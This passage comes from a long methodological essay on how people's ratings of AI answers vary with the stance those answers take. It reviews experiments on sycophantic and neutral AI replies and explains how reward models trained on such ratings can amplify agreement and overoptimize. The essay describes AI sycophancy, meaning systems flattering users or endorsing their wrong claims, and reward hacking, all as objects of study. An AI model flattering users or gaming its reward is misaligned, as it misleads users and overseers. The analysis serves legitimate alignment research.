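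She then tests the first group for a peak, using the rungs she chose in advance. The answer at +1 rates 0.38 points higher than the neutral one and 0.30 points higher than the one at +3. The standard error of each difference is 0.07, so both are clearly above zero. Lind and Mehlum's test also supports a peak, with slopes of +0.63 at 0 and −0.56 at +3 and a 90% interval for the peak from about +1.5 to +1.7. But the answers at +1 and +2 differ by only 0.11 points, which could be chance. She can be confident that the peak is within the ladder's range, but much less confident that +2 rates higher than +1 unless she trusts the quadratic.

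For the second group, the squared term is −0.21 with a standard error of 0.025, which is highly significant, but ratings show no sign of falling. The answer at +3 is rated 0.32 points higher than the one at +2, and the fitted slope at +3 is still slightly positive. When the curve is fitted to this group alone, the 90% interval for its peak is +2.9 to +3.6, so the data can't show whether ratings start to fall at the end of the ladder, just beyond it, or never.

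Next, she asks for positions again and estimates λ at 0.8. Dividing 1.59 by 0.8 gives a ratio of 1.99, so ratings from a rater truly at +1 would peak at +2, and ratings from one truly at +2 would peak at +4. The equation predicts the peak at +4, but the ratings can't confirm it because no answer exists there.

No one in the sample wants answers twice as far from neutral as their own views, but she would report that people do if she stopped here. The full ladders that each rater scored at the end reveal the mistake. For each rater at +1, she subtracts the score for the neutral answer from the score for the answer at +3. If everyone followed the mixed rule, these differences would centre on 0.6 and vary only through noise, with a standard deviation of 1.4 if the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. The actual standard deviation is about 2.3, and a histogram of the differences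 has two humps, near −1.2 and 2.4. Errors in the recorded positions blur the humps somewhat but don't merge them. She can check the noise level by having some raters score the same text twice.

A mixture model should then recover two types of roughly equal size. The general equation estimated the average correctly, and the tests correctly detected a peak in the first group's average but couldn't show which raters produced it.

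### What to settle before collecting ratings

These analyses involve many choices, and researchers who make them after seeing the ratings can often find the shape they hoped for. The study of AI use and creativity had a preregistration (a public plan filed before the analysis), but Simonsohn found that it didn't list the control variables or include a rule for interpreting the quadratic curve. Without the controls, the squared term was not significant (p = .14).

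A useful plan for a stance experiment specifies the position groups, the rungs to compare in each, the equation, the treatment of raters and texts, the method for estimating λ, and the rules for excluding people. It also sets the smallest fall in ratings that matters, say 0.15 points. Without this limit, a researcher may take a statistically insignificant fall as proof that ratings keep rising. If the estimated fall is 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.09, the 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.13 to a fall of 0.23, so the study hasn't ruled out a fall of 0.15 points or more.

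The plan should also say which results would count against each rule.

| Rule | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Raters at +1 score the answer at +3 above the one at +1, or the whole interval for the ratio lies above or below 1 after correction for λ |
| Directional | Raters at +1 score the answer at +3 below the one at +1 by more than 0.15 points, with the whole interval beyond that limit |
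| Neutrality | Raters at +1 score the answer at +1 above the neutral one, and raters at −1 do the same for the answer at −1 |
| One shared rule of any kind | Individual ladders differ by more than noise and errors in position can explain |

A defender of the directional rule could blame a fall in ratings at +3 on the region of acceptability, so the researcher should also compare raters at +1 with raters at +2 and predict that ratings from the +2 group will peak further out. Supporters of the proximity rule can likewise blame almost any ratio below 1 on errors in the recorded positions. The researcher should therefore state in advance the range of λ she considers plausible, and give up the proximity rule if no value in that range brings the ratio back to 1.

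## What experiments with AI answers have found so far

Experiments have found different relationships between the side an AI answer takes and how people rate it. In one study, trust rose and then fell as the answers became more supportive. In another, satisfaction rose and then levelled off. In two more, people preferred an AI that agreed with them to one that didn't. When Americans rated answers to political questions, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest scores to answers that seemed to take no side.

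Several of these studies varied how far the AI sided with the user, whatever the user's view was. On this ladder of agreement, an answer that fully endorses a mild view is on the same rung as one that fully endorses a radical view, although the two recommend different policies. Such a ladder can show how much agreement people like, but not whether they want stronger policies than the ones they support. On the car ladder, by contrast, the permanent ban is at +3 for all residents, whatever their own view, so a researcher can check whether the peak moves with *v*.

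### Five levels of support

Dian Yu and Pei-Luen Patrick Rau used the most levels of validation, in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. They described conflicts at work and in private life, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write five replies to each, one per level.

| Level | What the reply does with the user's view | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticises it | Corrective, challenging |
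| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it | Restrained, impersonal |
| Affirmative | Supports it within limits | Polite, mildly warm |
| Sycophantic | Takes the user's side | Strongly approving, full of praise |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it fully and glorifies it | Effusive, flattering, deferential |

Three experts checked that the levels were distinguishable. A questionnaire on personal conflicts had 501 valid respondents, and another on work conflicts had 502. Respondents read a series of conflicts, each with one reply, and rated the AI on seven-point scales.

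Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell at the two sycophantic levels, most clearly in work conflicts and in disputes about tasks. Perceived warmth also peaked at the affirmative level in most conditions, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again at the hyper-sycophantic level. None of the rating rules predicts this second rise. The simplest explanation is that effusive language sounds warm when somebody is upset, even to readers who don't trust it.

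Yu and Rau support these patterns with a plot and with F-tests, which compare the differences between levels with the noise in the ratings. The results were F = 61 for trust and F = 52 for competence, both far too large to be chance. But an F-test only tests whether the five averages are all equal. Shuffling the labels of the five levels would not change F, so a steady rise could give the same value as a peak. A direct test for a peak would compare the affirmative replies with the critical and the hyper-sycophantic ones.

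The study collected about nine ratings per person, so it could probably pass that test for its own texts. The result is less certain to hold for other texts. The F-tests have 9,009 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of ratings. A model that treated the texts as a sample would have had far fewer.

Tone is a more serious problem, because it changed at every level. Ratings may have fallen at the highest level because people dislike an AI that takes the user's side completely, or because they dislike gushing praise. The study's check on the levels can't separate these explanations. Its six questions cover, among other things, whether the reply aligned with the user's view and whether the praise felt exaggerated. Answers to them moved together so closely that a single factor accounted for 72% of their variation. Yu and Rau rightly take this as a sign of a reliable scale, but it also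 means that readers saw agreement and flattery rise together.

Respondents were also judging other people's conflicts, and nobody recorded whose side they were on. A respondent who thought the person in the story was partly right would roughly agree with the affirmative reply. If most respondents thought this, the closeness rule would produce the same peak even if they didn't dislike flattery.

### Four personas in conversations about policy

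In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain had 200 people each discuss their own opinions with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The topics were social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. The *baseline* version had no special instructions. The *objective* version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, the *soft-sycophantic* version to affirm first and disagree gently, and the *hard-sycophantic* version never to tell users they were wrong.

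Naveed and Fain also ran the four versions through standard sycophancy tests. The table shows two of the results, followed by the adjusted ratings from the conversations, given as points above the objective version on a five-point scale.

| Version | Replies that validate the user | Replies that accept the user's framing | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
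| Baseline | 78% | 50% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 59% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 72% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The baseline version received higher ratings than the objective version, but neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the baseline in respect, satisfaction or trust.

The baseline version already tended to agree with the user. On a set of two-answer questions about language research, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while an AI that ignored the user's view would do so about half the time. The objective version was close to neutral at 54.8%, and the hard-sycophantic version reached 89.5%. No version had instructions to oppose the user, so the experiment covers only the range from roughly neutral to strong agreement.

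The evidence for the plateau is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Satisfaction with the two sycophantic versions was 0.17 and 0.12 points below the baseline. The published confidence intervals for the comparisons with the objective version imply standard errors of 0.13 to 0.15. If the comparisons with the baseline are about as precise, the data are compatible with a fall of around 0.4 points, more than half the size of the rise. Ratings also had little room to go up, since satisfaction with the baseline averaged 4.41 out of 5.

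The hard version was no more validating than the soft one. The two differed mainly in how readily they accepted the user's assumptions. If ratings depend only on validation, both versions should get the same ratings, however validation affects them.

The rise may partly reflect blunter and shorter replies, as well as less agreeable ones, because the instructions for the objective version also asked it to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Naveed and Fain asked participants for their opinion and their confidence in it before each conversation, so their data could be used to compare people with mild and strong views, but their main comparisons are between versions of the AI.

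### What two positions can reveal

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that affirmed the user's behaviour in a personal conflict with one that didn't. In an experiment with imagined conflicts, people rated the affirming replies 9% higher in quality, an adjusted difference of 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of the two AIs over eight rounds. They also rated the affirming AI 9% higher, with an adjusted difference of 0.46 points (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66).

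The preference for affirmation therefore isn't limited to people reading about somebody else's quarrel. Cheng and colleagues checked that the affirming AI in the live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. In a separate test of 11 models, they had found that these systems affirm users' actions 50% more often than people do. The affirming AI is thus comparable to Naveed and Fain's baseline rather than to their sycophantic versions. Both studies find that people prefer the usual level of agreement to less of it. Cheng and colleagues tested only two levels, so they can't say how people would rate an AI that agreed more than usual.

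A larger experiment about public questions had the same limit, although it measured raters' positions more carefully. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) assigned 1,000 people in the UK to one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. Participants rated four statements about their topic, which placed them on a continuous scale from critical to favourable. They then talked for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 that argued either for or against the topic.

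| Rating | Correlation with favourable opinions, AI in favour | Correlation with favourable opinions, AI against |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Trust | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Satisfaction | 0.22 | −0.14 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.27 | −0.25 |

The more people favoured a position, the higher they rated the AI that argued for it and the lower they rated the one that argued against it. The relation is consistent but modest. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.14 for about 2%.

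These data reject the pure neutrality rule, under which the rater's own view makes no difference. Lewis and King's equation shows why they can't go further. If the two AIs are equally far from neutral, at +*c* and −*c*, a rater at *v* scores them

U(+c) = a − bv·v² − bc·c² + 2·b2·v·c

U(−c) = a − bv·v² − bc·c² − 2·b2·v·c

The difference between the scores is 4·*b2*·*v*·*c*. The constant *bc*, which sets how much the curve bends, cancels out. The experiment shows that *b2* is positive, so any peak lies on the rater's own side, but its position, (*b2*/*bc*) × *v*, could be just off the neutral point or far beyond the end of the scale. Measuring *v* on a continuous scale doesn't help, because the design doesn't vary *c²*.

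Eder and colleagues controlled part of the tone by making half of the AIs extroverted and half introverted, independently of the side each one took. The extroverted AIs seemed warmer, scoring 3.42 out of 5 against 3.03, but random assignment spread that difference evenly across both sides. A model acting as judge correctly identified the AI's side in all 50 simulated conversations it saw. Neither step measured how extreme the arguments were or how politely the AI disagreed.

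Participants rated an AI on their own side as more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking to one that opposed them. This difference in movement is partly built into the measure, because people who already agree with an AI have less room to move toward it. Even so, a high persuasiveness rating is poor evidence that an answer changed anyone's opinion.

### Adding a neutral position

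A third AI that took no side would have made it possible to calculate the missing constant. Its score at *c* = 0 is a − bv·v², so subtracting the average of the other two scores leaves bc·c². *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* had the three groups needed, but only 83 people. Song, Yang and colleagues asked them whether economic growth helps environmental protection, then had a chatbot oppose their view, reinforce it or give one argument on each side. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, though the relevant finding is about the people.

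Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.56 for the opposing chatbot, 5.49 for the balanced one and 5.17 for the reinforcing one. If the opposing and reinforcing chatbots were equally far from neutral, a quadratic curve through the three averages peaks at

c\* / c = (5.17 − 4.56) / (2 × (2 × 5.49 − 5.17 − 4.56)) = 0.24

or about a quarter of the way from the balanced chatbot to the reinforcing one. With 27 to 29 people per group, however, Fieller's method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.68. The upper part of this interval would put the reinforcing chatbot ahead of the balanced one, and indeed the difference between those two was not significant. Only the low trust in the opposing chatbot is well established.

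Parts of the design also favoured the balanced chatbot. The trust questions asked whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective, and an AI that gives both sides is likely to score well on that. The balanced chatbot also offered two arguments per turn, while the others needed to give only one. The opposing chatbot was at a further disadvantage because it switched sides whenever a participant came to agree with it, and two participants complained that it was inconsistent. All participants filled in the questionnaire only after a further discussion of about ten minutes with a researcher who disagreed with them, which may have affected how they remembered the chatbot.

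A study of news headlines, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), found the same order. People rated neutral headlines as the most accurate, followed by headlines that leaned toward their own side and then those that leaned toward the other. The comparison with AI answers is loose because perceived accuracy differs from liking and headlines don't contain recommendations.

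The order of the ratings narrows down where the peak is. If the curve is symmetric and the slanted texts are at −2 and +2, the midpoints between pairs of texts place the peak between 0 and +1. A rater who mostly values neutrality could have such a peak, but so could one who holds a mild view and rates texts higher the closer they are to it. Researchers who know only a rater's party or side can't tell these two raters apart.

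### Perceived slant in political answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall have produced the largest body of evidence on neutral answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared anonymous answers in pairs and judged which way each one leaned. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats saw this slant too, though less strongly than Republicans did.

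The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People saw less slant in these answers, rated them higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Because the researchers chose the instruction, this is better evidence than comparing answers the models wrote without one. But the instruction changed more than the position. Harrison notes that neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". One neutral answer, about the death penalty, acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments from both sides. Raters may have liked the caution or the extra arguments.

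The result is also less informative about Republicans than about Democrats. Most of the original answers leaned left, so all three rules predict that a typical Republican will prefer a neutral answer, because it is closer to her view, less opposed to her side and more neutral. For a Democrat, the rules make different predictions. The directional rule predicts that she will like the neutral answer less, and so does the closeness rule if her view is at least as far left as the original answer. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans, so part of the overall improvement comes from people whose ratings can't distinguish the rules.

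Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* covers a later round of the research, from late summer 2025. Each party's supporters rated the quality of answers slanted toward their own side higher than the other party's supporters did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher scores to answers that raters had judged unslanted. Taken at face value, this counts against the directional rule, because partisans preferred answers that gave their side no support.

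But the raters supplied the slant scores, and people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. For example, a Democrat might read ten answers that all lean equally mildly left, give five of them a 7 for quality and call them fair, and give the other five a 5 and call them slanted. Her "unslanted" answers would then score 2 points higher than her "slanted" ones, although all ten have the same slant. Grouping answers by the average judgement of many raters would reduce this problem, and grouping them by the judgement of raters from the other party would reduce it further. The experiment with the neutrality instruction doesn't depend on such labels, so its results among Democrats would be more convincing than the plot in the essay.

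*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) compares how much liberals and conservatives approve of the same answers, without using labels. Its 7,434 participants made 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 answers to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users, or about 130 evaluations per answer. Liberals approved of the models' default answers more than conservatives did, except for those of xAI's Grok. But in Hall's 2025 data, Grok seemed the most left-leaning model. Differences between model versions, prompts and measures could each explain the change, so a model's name is a poor guide to which side its answers take and how strongly.

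Approval was also lower when the prompt was politically charged than when it raised the same issue neutrally. A curve drawn from answers to neutral questions may therefore not hold for users who put their opinions into the question. The study has far more texts than the others, but each side's approval doesn't measure how strongly an answer takes a side.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Levels | Sides covered | Rater's position measured | Confounds controlled | Curve the results support |
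|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Rau | 5 | Critical of the user, neutral, and three degrees of support | No | Same conflicts at every level, but tone changed with each one | Peak in the middle for trust and competence, without a direct test |
| Naveed and Fain | 4 | Roughly neutral to strong agreement | Yes, on a five-point scale | Same underlying model, but tone and brevity varied | Rise, then a plateau or a modest fall |
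| Cheng and colleagues | 2 | Affirms the user or doesn't | No, only the user's role in the conflict | Warmth crossed with agreement in the imagined conflicts | Rise; no information on a peak |
| Eder and colleagues | 2 | For and against | Yes, on a continuous scale | Personality crossed with stance | Preference for the rater's own side; no information on a peak |
| Song and colleagues | 3 | Other side, balanced, own side | Only which side | One topic, but the number of arguments varied | Low trust in opposition; balanced and own side too close to separate |
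| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Default or neutral instruction; three groups by perceived slant | Mostly left-leaning and neutral | Only party | Same questions and anonymous models, but wording varied | Preference for neutral answers |

None of these studies offers both a mild and a strong answer on each side of a political question, so none includes the key comparison between a mild answer (+1) and a strong one (+3) on the same side. The only evidence that ratings fall as agreement increases comes from a series of answers in which flattery increased too.

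### Why one study found a fall and another a plateau

Yu and Rau's fall and Naveed and Fain's plateau may be parts of the same curve. Number the five levels of support from 0 (critical) to 4 (hyper-sycophantic), and suppose that everyone rates an AI at level *x* by the invented formula

rating = 5 − 0.3 × (x − 2.2)²

The next table shows what three studies would find if they took different levels from this curve.

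| Design | Levels offered | Ratings | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels of support | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5, 4.6, 5.0, 4.8, 4.0 | Rise, then fall |
| Four personas | 1, 2, 2.5, 2.8 | 4.6, 5.0, 5.0, 4.9 | Rise, then plateau |
| Criticism or affirmation | 0, 2 | 3.5, 5.0 | Rise |

The drop from 5.0 to 4.9 in the second row is real, but a study with 50 people per persona would almost certainly miss it.

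Yu and Rau's top level of sycophancy seems to have been stronger than Naveed and Fain's. It glorified the user, whereas Naveed and Fain told their most sycophantic version to be warm and agreeable and never to contradict the user. Naveed and Fain's levels were also closer together at the top. On this reading, ratings fall only when support becomes more effusive than anything Naveed and Fain tried.

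The study designs may also have affected the ratings. Yu and Rau's respondents rated several replies in a row, so an extravagant reply could have seemed worse right after a sensible one, while Naveed and Fain's participants talked to only one version and had nothing to compare it with. People may also notice flattery more easily when the AI flatters somebody else. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment shows that people like agreement about their own conflicts, but its affirming AI was no more agreeable than ordinary systems, so the experiment can't show whether they would also accept gushing praise.

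The results differ partly because of the questions participants were asked. Yu and Rau found the fall in ratings of trust and competence, while Naveed and Fain's clearest results were for respect and satisfaction. An AI that never contradicts people may feel respectful without seeming reliable. In Naveed and Fain's data, average trust was highest for the baseline, at 4.26, and the baseline is the only version they report as significantly more trusted than the objective one. A mild peak in trust would produce this pattern in a small sample, though chance could too.

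A single curve can't so easily explain why neutral answers did well in politics and badly in conversations about personal problems. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people would rather continue with an affirming AI than with a neutral or challenging one, even when all three had the same instructions on tone. The political raters preferred neutral answers to ones on their own side. But they hadn't asked the questions themselves, and the answers weren't addressed to them, so a neutral answer didn't deny them support they had hoped for. Someone who has just described a quarrel with her sister may hear neutrality as a refusal to take her side. Eder and colleagues' participants, who discussed public questions with an AI themselves, preferred one that agreed with them to one that opposed them, but they weren't offered a neutral one.

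## What each curve does to a reward model trained on the ratings

Whichever curve people's ratings follow, they influence an AI system through a reward model, which combines the judgements of many raters into one score per answer. This can change the curve, because raters who disagree are represented by the same score.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually collect pairwise choices and fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that can place texts on a ladder. An answer's reward, *r*, now takes the place of its position. If answer A's reward is 2 points above answer B's, the formula predicts that 88% of choices will go to A. The reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs *r*. For each recorded choice, the training program calculates

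loss = ln( 1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) )

and adjusts the network to make the total smaller. If 65 of 100 raters choose A, the loss is smallest when A's reward is ln(65/35) = 0.62 points above B's.

The network is trained without information about who made which choice, so it would learn the same lead of 0.62 whether 100 people slightly prefer A or 65 love it and 35 hate it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this kind of fitting treats disagreement as noise around a judgement that everyone shares.

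### Two thirds on one side

Suppose that two thirds of the raters are at +2 on cars, one third are at −2, and all of them follow the proximity rule, −(v − c)². Everyone rates the neutral answer −4. The answer at +2 gets 0 from the majority and −16 from the minority, an average of −5.33, so a reward model trained on these ratings will score the neutral answer higher.

The same people could instead choose between the two answers, each following the Bradley–Terry formula with her own scores in place of the rewards. Raters at +2 prefer the answer at +2 by 4 points, so they would choose it 98% of the time. Raters at −2 prefer the neutral answer by 12 points and would almost always choose it. The answer at +2 would therefore win ⅔ × 98%, or about 65%, of the choices, and a reward model trained on them would prefer it. Unlike a rating, a single choice can hardly record that the minority's dislike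 is three times as strong as the majority's liking.

The next table extends the example to the whole ladder, with every pair compared equally often.

| | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | −17.0 | −10.7 | −6.3 | −4.0 | −3.7 | −5.3 | −9.0 |
| Share of comparisons won | 26.2% | 41.4% | 48.5% | 51.8% | 63.6% | 66.0% | 52.5% |

A reward model trained on the ratings favors answers at +1, while one trained on the choices favors answers at +2. In the choices, the permanent ban even ranks slightly ahead of the neutral answer, although the ban's average rating is 5 points lower.

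The bottom row is the *Borda score*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to unlimited data, with no limits on its form, ranks answers in exactly this order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the same result and show that ordinary regression on ratings recovers the average instead. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from choices alone.

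Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring compromises over polarising answers. In this example, the answer at +2 still wins under the Borda rule, although a third of raters rank that answer sixth out of seven.

The winner also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the permanent ban, +1 moves ahead of +2, by 63.0% to 62.8%, because +2 no longer gains from easy wins over the ban. Including several near-identical texts at +3 would instead favor +2. Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which amounts to ranking answers by the number of pairs they win. That rule puts +1 first, because +1 beats +2 by 51% to 49% and every other answer by more.

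People use the numbers on a rating scale differently. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to pooled scores matches an average rater who may not correspond to anybody. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make a similar point about pooled choices, which they say produce the tastes of a "mythical user". They measure the harm as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction that training achieves. If people choose the best possible answer over the worst with odds of e¹⁰ to 1, and each person makes one comparison, this ratio is at least 5 in the worst case for any training method. The bound comes from specially constructed cases and doesn't estimate the ratio for real systems.

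Under the directional rule, ratings and pairwise choices agree. Raters at +2 rate the answer at +3 two points higher than the one at +2, and raters at −2 rate it two points lower, so about 63% of choices favour +3 (⅔ × 88% + ⅓ × 12%). The average rating also rises across the whole scale toward the majority's end, so both reward models push answers that way. If everyone prefers neutrality, both push answers toward 0. The choice between ratings and pairs therefore matters most when raters want answers close to their own views.

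### What stronger training does

Training then moves the AI system toward answers with higher rewards, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original system. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(β·r)

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose that the original system gives the neutral answer 80% of the time and the answer at +2 the other 20%. The 65% of choices for the latter give it a reward lead of 0.64. At β = 1, its share rises to 32%, at β = 5 to 86%, and at β = 10 to 99%. A majority of two to one among the raters has become near-unanimity in the system.

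A different problem arises if people rated only answers milder than the point where ratings start to fall. For example, suppose raters at +1 most like an answer at +2, twice as far out as their own view. They rate the answers at +1, +2 and +3 as 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 points above the neutral answer, and an answer at +4, perhaps a citywide ban, the same as the neutral answer. If the developer collected ratings only for the answers at 0 and +1, the reward model may learn that each step adds 0.6 points and predict 2.4 for the answer at +4.

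Suppose the original system gives the five answers from 0 to +4 with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%.

| Strength of training, β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score according to the reward model | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 1.86 | 2.26 |
| Average score raters would give | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Raters like the system better at first, then less than they did before training, while the reward keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mechanism for length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may still reward length where it no longer helps.

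*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the pattern in real training, though the rewards came from written grading criteria instead of human choices. A model trained on medical questions improved on a separate, harder test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. By step 600, its score on that test had fallen below that peak, while its training score had risen to 72%.

Some faulty rewards don't have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. On a ladder, the dangerous errors are those that grow with position. If raters do follow the directional rule, extending the line is correct, and raters will fully approve as the system becomes more extreme.

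Developers can collect new ratings as the system's answers change. In the example, a few ratings at +3 and +4 would reveal the fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new ratings slows the decline but helps less each time. A researcher can also include answers one or two rungs beyond any the present system writes, because training may push the system that far.

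### Agreement in preference data

Records of real choices don't include a stance ladder, but they can show whether people choose answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), an early study, examined pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. It described the pairs by 23 features and used a regression to see which ones predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

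*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a more limited effect in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The table adds a last column, calculated from the paper's figures, that leaves out pairs in which both replies agreed equally.

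| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Share for the more agreeable reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreeable replies weak, and much of it concerns valid claims, where agreeing is right. But the preference looks weak in large part because of ties, which can't train a reward model to prefer either level of agreement. When replies differed, people in two of the datasets chose the more agreeable one nearly 60% of the time, and strong training can magnify a preference of that size.

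The datasets differ most when users make invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, the more agreeable reply to such claims had a net advantage of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, it had a net disadvantage of 2.3 points. The instructions may explain the gap, but the people, questions and AI models also differed.

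Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for the same effect in reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. They then had a system write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the system agree with the error more often on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and correct the user more often on the rest. The same training method can increase or reduce agreement, depending on the reward.

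All these results concern agreement with the user, which is different from agreement with the rater. Reward models can also favour a side when no user has given an opinion. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on topics like climate and labour unions, and right-leaning statements higher on taxes.

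### Reward models for raters who differ

*Distributional preference learning* replaces the single reward with a range of possible scores for each answer. One version of the method by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts choices by

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This version fails on the two-thirds example. The answer at +2 has a true mean of −5.33 and a standard deviation of 7.5, and the neutral answer has a score of −4 from everyone, so the formula predicts that +2 will win 43% of choices instead of 65%. To fit the choices, the model has to put the mean for +2 above the neutral answer's, which is wrong. A second version gives each answer separate probabilities for several score levels. It can represent two thirds of raters at 0 and one third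 at −16, though other distributions would fit the choices too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the normal version, the answers themselves explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in the two halves, but 0.53 in the combined data, so the method detected the hidden disagreement. They then scored each answer by the low end of its range. With the second version, this reduced how often the model scored a harmful reply above a safe one from 25% under ordinary training to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

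On the car question, scoring answers by the low end of their ratings would favour the neutral answer, because no group rates it below −4. This result would come from the developer's decision to protect the minority from answers it hates, so it would not show that people want neutrality.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each rater their own ideal point, a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes. It has two forms. Model A scores an answer by its squared distance from the ideal point, which is the proximity rule in many dimensions. Model B multiplies the answer's coordinates by the rater's, as the directional rule multiplies *v* and *c*, but it first scales both sets to a fixed length, so a stronger answer in the same direction scores no higher. Testing the directional rule would require removing that scaling.

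PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices between images to which the researchers had added colour filters to create two groups with different tastes, compared with 75.4% for a single reward. Increasing the number of prototypes from one to five raised PAL's accuracy on real choices between text summaries only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions had already removed most differences between raters in such datasets.

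Later methods need less data per person or don't need to know who gave each rating. LoRe, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it, learns a few basic reward functions and then a short list of weights for each new rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new rater's preferences from a few of their choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a small set of reward functions, so that the share of functions preferring an answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. Three functions would nearly match the split in the car example, with two scoring the +2 answer above the neutral one and one scoring it below.

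None of these methods determines what the system should say. If it follows each user's reward, proximity raters will get answers at +2 and −2, and directional raters will get answers at the two ends of the scale. The system may also agree with users when it shouldn't. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

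### From vignettes to paid annotation

Raters in vignette studies usually judge answers from their own point of view, but the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. If an annotator at +2 takes that role seriously and the user's question suggests a position of −2, she should rate answers near −2 highest. The curve from the vignette study may still have the right shape, but the *v* in its formula is now the user's position rather than the annotator's.

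Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label replies to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent annotators do, because the user's side is then always their own. They didn't test this, but a stance experiment could, by having half of the raters write the questions and both halves rate the replies.

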